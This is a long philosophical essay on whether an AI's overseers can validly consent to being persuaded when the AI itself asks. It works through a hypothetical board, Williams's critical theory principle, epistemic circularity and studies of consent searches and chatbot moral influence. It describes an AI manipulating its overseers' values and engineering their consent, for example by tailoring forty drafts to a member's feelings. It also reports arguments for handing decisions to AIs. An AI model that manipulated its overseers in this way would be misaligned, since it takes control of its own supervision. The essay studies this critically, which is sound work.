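# Consent to persuasion obtained by the persuader

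## What it means to ask permission to argue

Consent to persuasion is permission that one party gives another to try to change its beliefs or values. This consent is problematic when the persuader is the one who asks for it, because the persuader may have obtained it with the same skill it would use to change the other party's mind. In practice, an AI that reasons better than its human supervisors might politely ask whether it may argue with them about their values, and they might agree only because it asked so persuasively.

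Suppose a ten-member board oversees an AI and has the authority to correct it, restrict it or shut it down. The AI has concluded that the board gives too little moral weight to animals. It asks the board for permission to argue this, though it could just start arguing in its next report. It explains what it would like to argue and why a hearing would be worth the members' time, and it answers their questions. The board agrees, and the AI makes its case over the following weeks. By the end, most members give animals more weight than they used to, and they go on to judge the AI's work by the new standard.

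The AI argued twice. Its explanation before the vote was already an attempt to persuade the board to listen, and nobody had given permission for that. The board also uses its values to decide whether the AI is behaving well, so if the AI changes those values, it changes the terms of its own supervision.

Permitting an argument is different from accepting its conclusion. A member who already thinks that animals deserve more weight may vote against the hearing because she dislikes the idea of an AI lobbying its overseers. Another may vote for it and remain unpersuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one agent as consenting to another's doing something to her "under a certain description". Here the description was "making a case about animals", so the board agreed to hear the case, not to believe it. It is doubtful that anyone could agree to believe it,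 since people come to hold a belief because the reasons look good to them and not because they have authorized it. A valid permission is therefore no evidence that animals matter more, and a bad permission remains bad even if the conclusion is true. The description can still be incomplete. If the AI knows that any hearing will convert at least eight of the ten members, "making a case" leaves out most of what it is asking for.

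### What consent does and when it counts

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, a chapter on bioethics, explain this as the waiver of a right. A surgeon who cuts a competent patient assaults him unless he has validly consented. Consent is usually considered valid if the person is competent to decide, has adequate information and decides voluntarily. DeGrazia and Millum count five conditions, because they split information into what the asker discloses and what the other person understands, and add an outward sign of agreement such as a nod or a signature. None of these conditions requires the decision to be wise. People have a right to decide foolishly, so the board's consent might be valid and still be a mistake.

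The ten board members are ordinary adults and probably meet the competence condition. Some bioethicists treat competence as specific to the kind of decision, and exposing one's values to a much better reasoner may be harder to think about than anything else on the board's agenda. But on DeGrazia and Millum's account, the members need only be able to understand what they are permitting and reason about whether to permit it.

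The requirement to inform is harder to meet, at least for the asker. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a man, Diego, with a sore neck. A friend who knows no better offers to crack it, Diego agrees, and the friend twists it too far. Then they imagine an osteopath who makes the same offer knowing that the twist is unsafe. Diego understands the same amount in both cases, but his consent is invalid only in the second, because the osteopath controls his decision by withholding the risk. They conclude that the asker must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and thinks the other person would reasonably expect to hear. An AI that can forecast how the hearing will go must therefore tell the board its forecast. If it has no idea how the members will react, its position is closer to that of Diego's friend.

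Consent is voluntary only if it is free of another party's illegitimate control, so the kind of influence matters. Coercion gets compliance through force or a credible threat. DeGrazia and Millum define the motivational form of manipulation as intentionally getting someone to act on desires that the person would not, on reflection, consider sufficient reason to act. Persuasion tries to affect a decision through the honest use of reasons.

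Philosophers disagree most about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each kind misses some clear cases. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation, however defined, undermines consent. But DeGrazia and Millum describe a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy until his team sends in a young doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees to the treatment. They consider the manipulation a wrong that the benefit may outweigh, and the consent valid because he kept his options and had all the facts.

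By that standard, a board that the AI had charmed into granting it a hearing would have given valid consent. This is harder to accept than the verdict on the patient. The doctor's charm affected one treatment, and the patient could later judge by his own unchanged values whether she had done him a favor. But the hearing that the AI won by charm could change the values the board would use to make that judgment.

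### Why honest argument might need permission

If the AI offers only honest reasons, it may seem to need no permission. DeGrazia and Millum regard persuasion as ethically unproblematic and think that, if anything, it strengthens a person's capacity to decide. People don't usually ask permission before disagreeing with a colleague. On this view, the board has no right against being persuaded that it could waive, and the AI's request is a courtesy.

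In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, a writer on AI safety, gives a reason to doubt that the everyday rule carries over. He asks whether it is wrong to have a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees, and then whether it is wrong to brainwash people into obedience. Almost everyone finds the conversation harmless, and most people object to the brainwashing. He then supposes that they are the same act. No human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI might be able to. Nobody knows how hard it is, and people have fallen in love in less time. People's stated preferences are an unreliable guide here, because their "ok" to a chat may rest on an assumption about what a chat can do. When the board agrees to hear arguments, its members draw on a lifetime of hearing them from people of roughly their own ability.

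Honesty is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an AI with thousands of true considerations available can choose the dozen that will move a particular member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this worry even about plain information, which may manipulate people through what is selected. DeGrazia and Millum's example of persuasion is a doctor who tries to present the relevant facts in a balanced way, but an advocate's case need not be balanced.

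Experiments from 2026 show effects that are real but far smaller than Armstrong's. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of misdeeds on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. On half the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push participants toward leniency if their rating was above the midpoint and toward strictness if it was below. Low initial ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 after the discussion and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High initial ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings on the control scenarios barely changed.

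The sample is small. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings might have drifted on their own, though the researchers report further analyses that rule this out. They conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. These ratings are indirect evidence, because someone can notice a push without finding it especially convincing. A warning might not have helped either. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when researchers had told them about the bias.

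Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether chatbots could move people toward a whole moral theory. They gave one chatbot deontological principles, on which some rules hold whatever the consequences, and another utilitarian principles, on which the best act is the one that produces the most well-being. Each of 124 participants discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the two, and each group moved toward its chatbot's theory. Two weeks later the gap between the groups had narrowed to roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026.

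The direction of these shifts matters more for the board than their size. The same technique made people stricter or more lenient, more deontological or more utilitarian, depending on what the experimenters had asked for. A group's change of mind after talking to an AI is therefore weak evidence that the new view is better, and the people in the group cannot easily tell whether it is. The marking guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, counts a changed moral view as genuine learning when the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. This is a sensible way to sort chat logs, but it would give little protection against a persuader skilled enough to produce that feeling.

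In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a lot of control, when they can manipulate any indicator of those wishes, "even inadvertently". His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. By choosing the setting, she more or less determines the child's choice. The AI is in the same position if it can predict how each board member will respond to each wording of the request. It has to choose some wording, and that choice goes a long way toward determining the answer.

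Kumar stresses that a central part of the problem remains even when the stronger party acts out of love or strict principle, so a well-meaning AI does not escape it. He lists intelligence and private knowledge among the forms of power, and suggests that the only real solution may be to remove the difference in power. If the AI's persuasive skill led the board to consent to the use of that skill, the consent is circular. The philosopher Bernard Williams's critical theory principle provides a test for this circularity. It holds that accepting a justification does not count if the power being justified produced the acceptance.

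A commenter on *Consent across power differentials* argued that a much smarter being that cares about a weaker one's welfare will often, and rightly, guide it without its consent toward things it would agree to if it were equally capable. The commenter wrote that consent presumes each person is the best judge of their own well-being, and that a superintelligence might be a better one. Another commenter quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks looking after others' welfare, as the carer defines it, mainly makes sense when they are much less capable than the carer. Kumar replied to that comment that he was very wary of such a judgment because of paternalism. The more immediate objection for the board is that this defense of acting without consent assumes the AI has its overseers' welfare at heart, when the board exists because nobody can yet take that for granted.

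### Why a board might want to hear the argument

Refusing every such request would avoid all this, but the AI may be right about animals, and a board that never lets it argue keeps whatever moral errors it has. Matthew Adelstein, under the name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), emphasizes this risk in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He points out that nearly every past society practiced some oppression that now looks monstrous, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get morality right. His main example, which is close to the board's, is that wild animals suffer in enormous numbers but count for nothing in most decisions, mostly because people have never considered the question.

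Adelstein argues for more than giving AIs a hearing. He expects people to ignore an AI that merely told them about wild animals, so he wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions themselves, once people have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and have tested them on smaller matters. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* he gives odds of about 60 percent that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Readers objected that nobody can verify superior moral judgment without already knowing the answers, and that whoever controls the AIs would capture every institution at once. He answered that his claim is conditional on AIs that really are wise and virtuous. In one of his routes to the handoff, AIs improve collective decision-making, people come to appreciate how much humans get wrong, and they then permit AIs to decide. This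 route also raises the board's problem, because the AIs would have helped to produce the permission.

In November 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over ceding decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, clinging to control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that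 people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but he called it absurd to suggest that he favors surrendering free will. Axios stood by its story. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguishes from letting it drive a car or design a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

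Amodei's standard, according to Castro's report, is that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The board's vote on the hearing looks like a small example of such a process, but it would look the same if the AI had talked the members into it.

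## Testing whether a consent is circular

The case against the board's vote runs in five steps.

1. The AI wants permission to use its persuasive skill on the board's values.
2. The AI's persuasive skill produced the board's yes.
3. Permission to use a power does not count if that same power produced the permission.
4. Without permission that counts, the AI wrongs the board by trying to change its values.
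5. So the AI wrongs the board if it goes ahead.

Premise 1 tacitly assumes that the AI uses the same skill before and after the vote. Getting a busy committee to add an item to its agenda takes a different skill from changing what people care about. If the AI had won the vote by offering to finish the board's annual report early, the consent might be worthless because of the bribe, but it would not be circular. In the example, the skill does seem to be the same. At both stages, the AI finds the considerations that will move a particular member and phrases them in the way most likely to persuade her.

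Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and it may be true of only some members. For years, one member has wanted the board to discuss animals, and would have said yes even if the caretaker had read out the request. Another meant to vote no until the AI told her that the hearing would take only two hours. Even she may have been persuaded more by the length of the hearing than by the AI's skill.

Premise 4 depends on whether honest argument ever needs permission. For someone who thinks it never does, the circularity is harmless, because the AI was free to argue anyway. Armstrong's comparison of a pleasant chat with brainwashing is the main reason to accept the premise for a very capable AI. Even if the premise is accepted, a failed consent returns the board to its position before the AI asked and doesn't count as a refusal, so someone can ask again.

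The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which adapts the critical theory principle. Williams designed that principle for governments and social classes, so the premise needs a separate defense when the power is skill in argument.

### Williams's instructors

In *Truth and truthfulness*, Williams (2002) wants a way to criticize an unjust society without simply holding it to the critic's own values. He imagines a society in which one group has more power than another, and a story that justifies the difference. The powerful at least profess the story, and the weaker group mostly accepts it. Williams argues that if the stronger group's power is the basic cause of this acceptance, the acceptance does not legitimate the arrangement, which is to that extent unjust. He reasons that coercion alone cannot make anything legitimate, and that some ways of giving people beliefs are coercive.

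The test is easy to apply to rulers who drug or condition their subjects, as in *Brave New World*. Williams is more interested in societies where the powerful also believe the story that justifies their power. The test therefore still applies to an AI that sincerely thinks the board would benefit from the hearing.

To show how people might discover such a circle, Williams follows the weaker group through four thoughts. They begin by believing that their society is basically just. They then notice that they believe this only because members of the powerful group, whom he calls the instructors, trained them to. Next they see that the instructors' authority comes from the system itself, so it is sound only if the system is just. Finally they see that the instructors' belief in their own authority has good explanations that would hold even if the system were unjust. They now have no reason to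 take the instructors' word. Williams thinks they should reject the system rather than just doubt it, because without the instructors' authority, the system is only one group's advantage over another.

Pupils are also taught mathematics and geography by people with power over them, often under compulsion, but Williams thinks these lessons survive this scrutiny. People would have no obvious reason to teach these things unless they were probably true, and the lessons themselves suggest other ways of finding out whether they are. His general test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

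The board can go through the same steps. The AI's explanation convinced its members that the hearing is worth having. That explanation deserves trust only if the AI is a good judge of what its overseers should listen to, which is one of the things the board exists to find out. The AI also wants the hearing, so it had a motive to give the explanation whether or not it was true. A member can check parts of the explanation, as a pupil can check a sum. For example, she can find out how many animals the board's decisions affect. It is much harder for her to check an assurance that the hearing will leave her judgment intact.

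### Letting a source vouch for itself

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams applied the principle more narrowly, in a theory of when a state is legitimate. He discounts any acceptance "produced by the coercive power" that the acceptance is supposed to justify. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022), Aytac reads this as a ban on epistemic circularity, as the philosopher Michael Bergmann defines it. On Bergmann's definition, my belief that a source is trustworthy is epistemically circular if I depended on that source in forming it.

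*Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante, 2011) discusses Bergmann's example of a juror who doubts a witness. Another juror reports having overheard the witness call himself trustworthy, and the first juror declares the matter settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites a similar case from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Asking doesn't help, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

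But some circles are hard to avoid. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them at some point. The philosopher William Alston argued that the same is true of memory and reasoning, so a ban on every epistemic circle might leave people knowing nothing. Bergmann therefore calls a circle malignant if the person already doubts the source or ought to, and benign otherwise. Bondy and Delaplante reject this division. They argue that if the case for a source would look just as good were the source unreliable, it gives no reason to trust the source, whether or not anyone had doubts. For example, someone who has lost her sense of smell to a cold can't find out whether milk is sour by sniffing it, because she would smell nothing either way.

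The board does not have to settle this dispute. It supervises the AI because nobody can yet assume the AI is trustworthy, so its members ought to have doubts. A circle would therefore be malignant even by Bergmann's more lenient standard. Aytac also classes Williams's own cases as malignant, because rulers are too biased toward keeping their position to be trusted to judge whether they deserve it.

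*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", is told yes, and believes it. Barnett argues that this mistake has little to do with the subject of the question, since Raymond had no grounds for believing the stranger about anything, including the weather. If Barnett is right, the board would gain little by forbidding the AI to vouch for itself. An AI that describes only the lives of farm animals is still an unverified source, and consent based on its description is no safer.

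The board needs independent grounds for trust, and it may have some if its members have checked the AI's earlier reports against sources other than the AI. Barnett also discusses Roxanne, who reads her fuel gauge for ten days, assumes each time that the tank matches the reading, and concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. A board that judged the AI's past advice by the AI's own reports of how things turned out would make the same mistake. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* is more lenient. It holds that trusting a witness solely on his own word is dogmatic, but that a critical listener may fairly judge him from a rich body of testimony. This works best with witnesses who have trouble keeping a false story consistent. An AI that reasons better than the board would have less trouble, and even a well-checked record on matters of fact is little evidence of what happens when the AI argues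 about values.

The board's consent may not be epistemically circular. If the AI made the request irresistible without reassuring anyone, the members formed no belief about the AI's reliability. Their consent would still be circular in the sense of premise 3, because the AI's skill produced it. A ban on epistemic circularity therefore rules out consents that rest on the AI's assurances but may miss others.

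### A failed test is not an accusation

Williams meant his principle to expose subtle coercion, and Aytac thinks it does this badly. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders, which gives the ruler and the other citizens (the insiders) a strong shared identity. The insiders accept the ruler's authority only because of that bond, so their acceptance is a product of the ruler's power and fails the test. But the ruler used that power on the outsiders, and nobody coerced the insiders. The ruler may even share the insiders' bias and see no more clearly than they do. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who feels safer after a police officer arrests an aggressor and then grows careless about other dangers. The officer's power affected her beliefs for the worse but did not dominate her.

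Aytac therefore adds that acceptance fails to count only if the power that solely created it was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. The board's case usually meets this condition, since the AI uses its skill on the people who vote. A harder case is a member who missed the AI's presentation and votes yes because she always follows a colleague whom the AI convinced. Aytac's distinction also helps whoever announces the result. A chair who sets aside a circular yes can say that the members' agreement lacked proper support without accusing the AI of dominating anyone, since the AI may have tried honestly to do its job well.

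The political philosophers Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene argue that a government's support has weight even if its own power helped to create it, provided that it rules in line with its subjects' values and they see that it does. By analogy, a board that is content with the hearing has given sufficient approval. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, replies that people cannot tell a genuine political order from disguised domination if the order has distorted their view of it. He compares self-justifying power to a scholar refereeing her own paper. She may be its best critic, but a journal editor who knowingly used her report would be reckless, because the procedure is unreliable even if the report happens to be fair.

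Rossi's comparison to refereeing one's own paper fits an AI that asks the board for permission and also supplies the board's whole picture of what it is permitting. Rossi admits that his view has radical implications and could call many accepted structures into question, "from states to families". He does not expect to eliminate the effects of power, so he aims to find out how far they can be reduced. A board will also have to settle for reducing the AI's influence, since every wording of a request has some effect on the answer.

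### Whether skill in argument is the right kind of power

Williams's 2005 wording mentions only coercive power, and the AI threatens nobody. The board members can also walk out, whereas even indoctrination in schools rests on force, as Aytac points out, because the state compels parents to send their children.

Rossi would extend the principle to non-coercive political power and thinks the word "coercive" could mislead, because it suggests that the worry is about violence. Williams gives this some support. He wrote in 2002 that persuasion, however benign or rational, is "still a species of power", but he meant this as a warning against applying the principle too widely. A belief caused by someone's power is not necessarily discredited, and a good teacher replaces compulsion with other powers of persuasion. Williams also rejected the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's proposal to test beliefs by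 imagining a discussion free of improper power. He doubted that anyone could say in general terms, before the discussion, which power would be improper.

So extending the principle from force to skill in argument needs a separate argument. One defect of agreement at gunpoint is that the victim would have agreed whatever the merits of the proposal, and things other than force can have the same effect. Suppose the AI could get the board to agree just as readily to a hearing about animals, a hearing about abolishing the board and a hearing that would leave the members confused and miserable. The board's agreement would then be no better evidence of the merits than a signature at gunpoint. Ordinary skill in argument is different, because a good lawyer wins more cases than a bad one but still tends to lose the hopeless ones. The principle should therefore apply to skill in argument to the extent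 that the skill works regardless of the merits.

### A yes as evidence

Consent can be evidence that the arguing would be good for the board, because people usually know something about their own interests. It can also authorize the arguing, and a consent may do only one of these.

The evidence is easier to measure. Suppose that before the vote there is an even chance, 0.5, that the arguing would be good for the board. If someone makes a plain request, the board says yes 80 percent of the time when the arguing would be good and 20 percent of the time when it would be bad. These figures are invented. The probability that the arguing would be good, given a yes, is the share of all yeses that come from good cases:

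(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

Suppose a highly skilled asker gets a yes 95 percent of the time when the arguing would be good and 90 percent of the time when it would be bad. The same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.925, or about 0.51, so the board's yes raises the probability that the arguing would be good by only about one percentage point.

| Request | Yes if the arguing would be good | Yes if it would be bad | Probability of good after a yes | Probability of good after a no |
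|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Skilled at winning | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Skilled at explaining | 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the asker's skill helps the board tell good proposals from bad ones, so the board's yes is better evidence than a yes to a plain request. A yes is therefore uninformative when the two rates are close, and a high success rate does no harm by itself. In the middle row, a refusal is more informative than an agreement because the board rarely refuses.

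Adding voters helps only a little. If the middle row described each member separately, and the ten members decided independently, a unanimous yes would raise the probability only to 0.63. It would take 26 such members, all in favor, to match one member's yes to a plain request. Real members talk to each other and hear the same presentation, so their votes are weaker evidence than independent votes would be.

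A board will seldom know which kind of request it received. If it thinks a plain request and one from an asker skilled at winning are equally likely, a yes raises the probability that the arguing would be good from 0.50 to 0.61. It also raises the probability that the asker was skilled at winning from 0.50 to 0.65, because skilled askers get more yeses. A board that agrees therefore has a reason to look harder at how it was asked.

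### A yes as authorization

None of this shows that the consent fails to authorize the AI, since a foolish consent can still be valid. A board member might vote for every hearing on the principle that a board should listen to everyone. Her vote is no evidence about whether this hearing will do any good, because she would have voted yes either way. But the policy is her own, so her consent authorizes the AI as far as one member's consent can.

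The opposite case is a benevolent AI that can engineer almost any answer and engineers a yes only when the hearing would be good for the board. Its figures might match the last row of the table, so a yes would be excellent evidence. But the AI would still have decided what the board said. Kumar's point that love does not remove the problem of power applies here, because the AI's kindness improves the outcome without making the decision the board's.

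The argument about authorization is therefore about control. A right to refuse gives a person control over whether others may do a certain thing to her, and she exercises that control when she consents. If the party seeking permission, here an AI, can settle her answer in advance, it has taken over that control. Her yes then expresses the AI's will, so the AI has in effect given itself permission.

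Williams comes close to this when he says that people under an unjust system lack freedom in its most basic sense, which is "not being in the power of another", and especially not being in another's unrecognized power. He was writing about societies, so applying his point to a single act of consent is an inference. Rossi objects that this ideal of freedom brings morality into what should be a purely political theory. That objection has little force here, because consent is already a moral notion.

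DeGrazia and Millum, who accepted the charmed cancer patient's consent, would probably be more lenient. The argument from control need not rule out that consent, since the patient might well have enjoyed the young doctor's company and still refused. It applies fully only when the asker's skill leaves the other person no real chance of refusing. Between these extremes, the more control the asker has, the more it damages the consent.

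### Interest, origins and good reasons

Everyone who asks for consent wants a yes. Surgeons want to operate and researchers want volunteers, so if the asker's interest alone spoiled consent, hardly any would survive. Williams requires more than interest. In his most explicit statement, a person loses her reason to go on accepting a moral claim when she learns that somebody's power is the "sole reason" she accepts it and also that her acceptance is in their interest. Aytac's quotation of the sentence leaves out the second condition, which matters because an interest explains why the asker would recommend the hearing even if it were a bad idea. The instructors had such an interest, unlike the geography teacher. The interest gives the board a reason to examine the consent, but the result depends on how far the asker's power produced the yes.

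Philosophers also warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. The board may have agreed for bad reasons to a hearing that is in fact worthwhile. This warning is correct when consent is treated as evidence about the hearing, and Rossi builds it into his account. Exposing a self-serving justification removes that support for an institution but proves nothing against the institution itself. A board that discards a circular consent should therefore look for other evidence about the hearing, not conclude that it would be harmful. The warning doesn't apply when consent is treated as authorization, just as a good contract doesn't make a forged signature valid. Consent is an act rather than a belief, and its origin helps determine whose act it was.

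A more difficult objection is that good reasons are supposed to change minds. If the AI gave the board excellent reasons for a hearing and the board agreed because of them, its consent is no worse for having been obtained by persuasion. This seems right, and a theory of consent that penalized good explanations would be perverse. A person who responds to good reasons is using her own judgment, and the last row of the table shows that her consent can be better evidence too. But the objection holds only if the board agreed because the reasons were good, and the fact that the AI gave good reasons does not establish that. An AI that could have persuaded the board with bad reasons may happen to have used good ones, in which case their quality made no difference to the board's answer. Finding out whether it did requires presenting the same reasons without the AI's persuasive skill.

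### Two questions to ask about a yes

Williams's "sole reason" is a demanding standard, and nobody can tell from a show of hands whether a vote meets it. Asking two questions about each member who voted yes gives an approximate test.

- Would she have agreed if someone else had asked?
- Does she still agree once she learns how her yes came about?

The other asker in the first question should be an ordinary person with no stake in the answer, who has the same facts and reasons but writes the request in their own words, since a clerk reading out the AI's script would still be using the AI's choice of words. If the member would have agreed when this person asked, the AI's power was not the only reason she agreed. The answer has to be an estimate because nobody can run the same vote twice on the same person, but experiments on how askers affect answers give some idea of the size of the effect.

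The second question applies Williams's test to a decision. Suppose the AI drafted forty versions of the request, predicted how the member would react to each, and chose the one that brought up her old dog. Someone then tells her this. Her consent survives if she says the hearing is still a good idea and can give reasons, but not if she feels that she agreed only because of the dog.

The answers can conflict. A member might have turned down anyone else but stand by her yes to the AI because the board's own checks show that it knows the subject unusually well. That is a good reason to treat askers differently if she can support it without the AI's help. If her only reason is that she finds the AI convincing, her yes should not count. Another member would have agreed no matter who asked, but she is so annoyed about the forty drafts that she changes her mind. Her original yes was not circular,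 but she has withdrawn it, so the board should record a no.

Williams saw a difficulty that especially affects the second question. Almost any history of a belief passes if people judge it entirely by their current beliefs, but if they use standards wholly foreign to them, the result has little to do with them. He proposes starting from their current beliefs and imagining those beliefs being subjected to criticism. For the board, this means that someone other than the AI should explain how the member came to say yes and press the member on it, because the AI could make its own methods sound charming. The board must then choose that person, which can raise the same problem again.

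Suppose the vote was seven to three in favor, and three of the seven yes votes fail the test. If the chair treats those three as abstentions, the request still passes four to three, unless the board's rules require a majority of all ten members. The board should settle which rule applies before the AI makes its request, because afterwards the AI would have an interest in that argument too.

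## Estimating how much of a yes is owed to the asker

Suppose that eight of the ten board members agree to the hearing when the AI asks, and that six would have agreed if an ordinary person with no stake in the answer had asked instead. Then at least two of the eight yeses depended on who asked. The number would be three if one of the six distrusts the AI and would have said yes only to the ordinary person, because then only five members would have agreed whichever of the two asked.

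Anyone judging the consent has to estimate the second figure from what people do in similar situations. The closest parallels are searches and police questioning, where the party asking for permission is usually the one that will use it.

### Asking for a stranger's phone

In the United States, police may search someone without a warrant if the person voluntarily consents. Courts often judge whether consent was voluntary by considering whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested how well people can judge this when they are not the ones being asked. Undergraduate experimenters in ordinary clothes individually asked 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them over, so the experimenter could take the phone out of the room "to check for some things". Another 194 people came to the laboratory, read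 the same request and predicted how they and others would respond.

In the first of two experiments, 100 of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones for a search did so. Only 28 percent of the people asked for predictions thought they would hand over their own, and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 people complied without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what the search was for.

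*Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports three more experiments. In one, the experimenter asked to read people's browser search history, which many would rather keep private. The same kind of gap appeared in the others, when the request was to search purses and backpacks, and when the researchers used a more representative sample and paid people for accurate predictions.

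| Request | Expected to comply | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked phone, first experiment (2019) | 28% | 97% |
| Unlocked phone, second experiment (2019) | 12% | 90% |
| Unlocked phone, with a reminder of the right to refuse (2019) | 30% | 83% |
| Browser history on an unlocked phone (2024) | 27% | 92% |
| Car search by Los Angeles police (2006 records) | 65% | 99.98% |

In the first four rows, people predicted their own behavior. The last row comes from police records, which Sommers and Bohns used to check whether the gap extended beyond students and laboratories. Over six months, the Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. Online participants guessed on average that about two thirds had agreed, although they could win a dollar for a nearly exact guess.

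If the predictions show what people would want on reflection, about seven in ten of the yeses in the first experiment came from the pressure of actually being asked. But the people who handed over their phones may have shown that they care less about privacy than they like to think. Sommers and Bohns doubt this, pointing out that most smartphone owners put up with locking and unlocking their phones all day, and that 17 people in the second experiment handed theirs over and then said a reasonable person would have refused. They also admit that they cannot tell from their design whether the predictions or the responses of people who were actually asked show what people really prefer.

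The experiments also compare a real request with an imagined one. They don't compare different askers, and someone with no use for the phones might have collected nearly as many. Some of the pressure on the board would therefore remain if a clerk asked on the AI's behalf, and the AI is responsible only for the rest.

### Why people say yes, and whether a reminder helps

Sommers and Bohns suggest three explanations for the high compliance. People may defer to whoever seems to be in charge. They may want to avoid insulting the asker, since refusing implies that the asker is untrustworthy or the request improper. Or they may agree out of habit to any request that comes with a reason, however empty. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier "because I have to make copies" as readily as they did when the stranger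 was in a rush.

These explanations apply unevenly to the board. It has authority over the AI, so its members have no reason to defer to the AI's rank, though they may defer to its knowledge. Embarrassment probably matters less too, because an AI can put its request in a written report that members read alone, and Bohns and her colleagues found in earlier research that people agree less often to requests made by email or flyer than to those made in person. The third explanation fits the board better. A busy committee may well approve an agenda item because it comes with a paragraph of justification, without checking whether the paragraph gives a real reason.

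Reminding people that they may refuse may do little to reduce compliance. In the second experiment, the experimenter told half the participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of those reminded, 81 percent knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of the others. But 83 percent of them still complied, compared with 90 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reminded participants also did not report feeling significantly freer, whether they complied or refused.

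With only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, its figures are compatible with anything from a small rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points. Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that the effect is small. Ohio began requiring police to tell drivers they were free to leave before asking to search their cars, and the researcher Illya Lichtenberg found no fall in consent afterward. Many drivers told him they hadn't believed the officer, and police searched some of these drivers' cars even though they refused.

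The reminder may also mislead whoever judges the consent. Of the predictors who read it, 30 percent expected that they would hand over their phones, compared with 12 percent of those who did not read it, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. If the difference is real, a line in the AI's request saying that the board is free to refuse would make the request look more acceptable to an outsider but do little for the members who have to answer it.

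### Permission to question a suspect

Police questioning resembles the hearing more closely than a search does, because the suspect agrees to further persuasion. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), American police have had to tell suspects in custody that they may stay silent and may have a lawyer. Prosecutors can generally use a suspect's answers as evidence only if the suspect first waived those rights. The officers who want to question the suspect also give the warning and ask for the waiver.

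*Miranda's Revenge* (Leo, 1996) draws on more than 500 hours of fieldwork and on 182 interrogations, which Leo watched in person or on video at three police departments. Of the suspects, 78 percent waived their rights, and 64 percent of those questioned said something incriminating. One detective told Leo that getting a confession was "really all just one big con game", and Leo also compares interrogation to a confidence trick, in which the detective wins the suspect's trust and persuades him that they share an interest.

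Leo and White (1999), in *Adapting to Miranda*, describe how detectives make the waiver seem unimportant. Some just read the warning from a card and ask whether the suspect understands and agrees, but more often they start with friendly small talk and then present the warning as paperwork. They may read it quickly in a flat voice, call it a formality, or joke that the suspect has heard it many times on television. Others first tell the suspect that they want to hear his side of the story, so that the warning stands between him and something he wants to do. Some go straight from the warning to the first question, as if he had already agreed.

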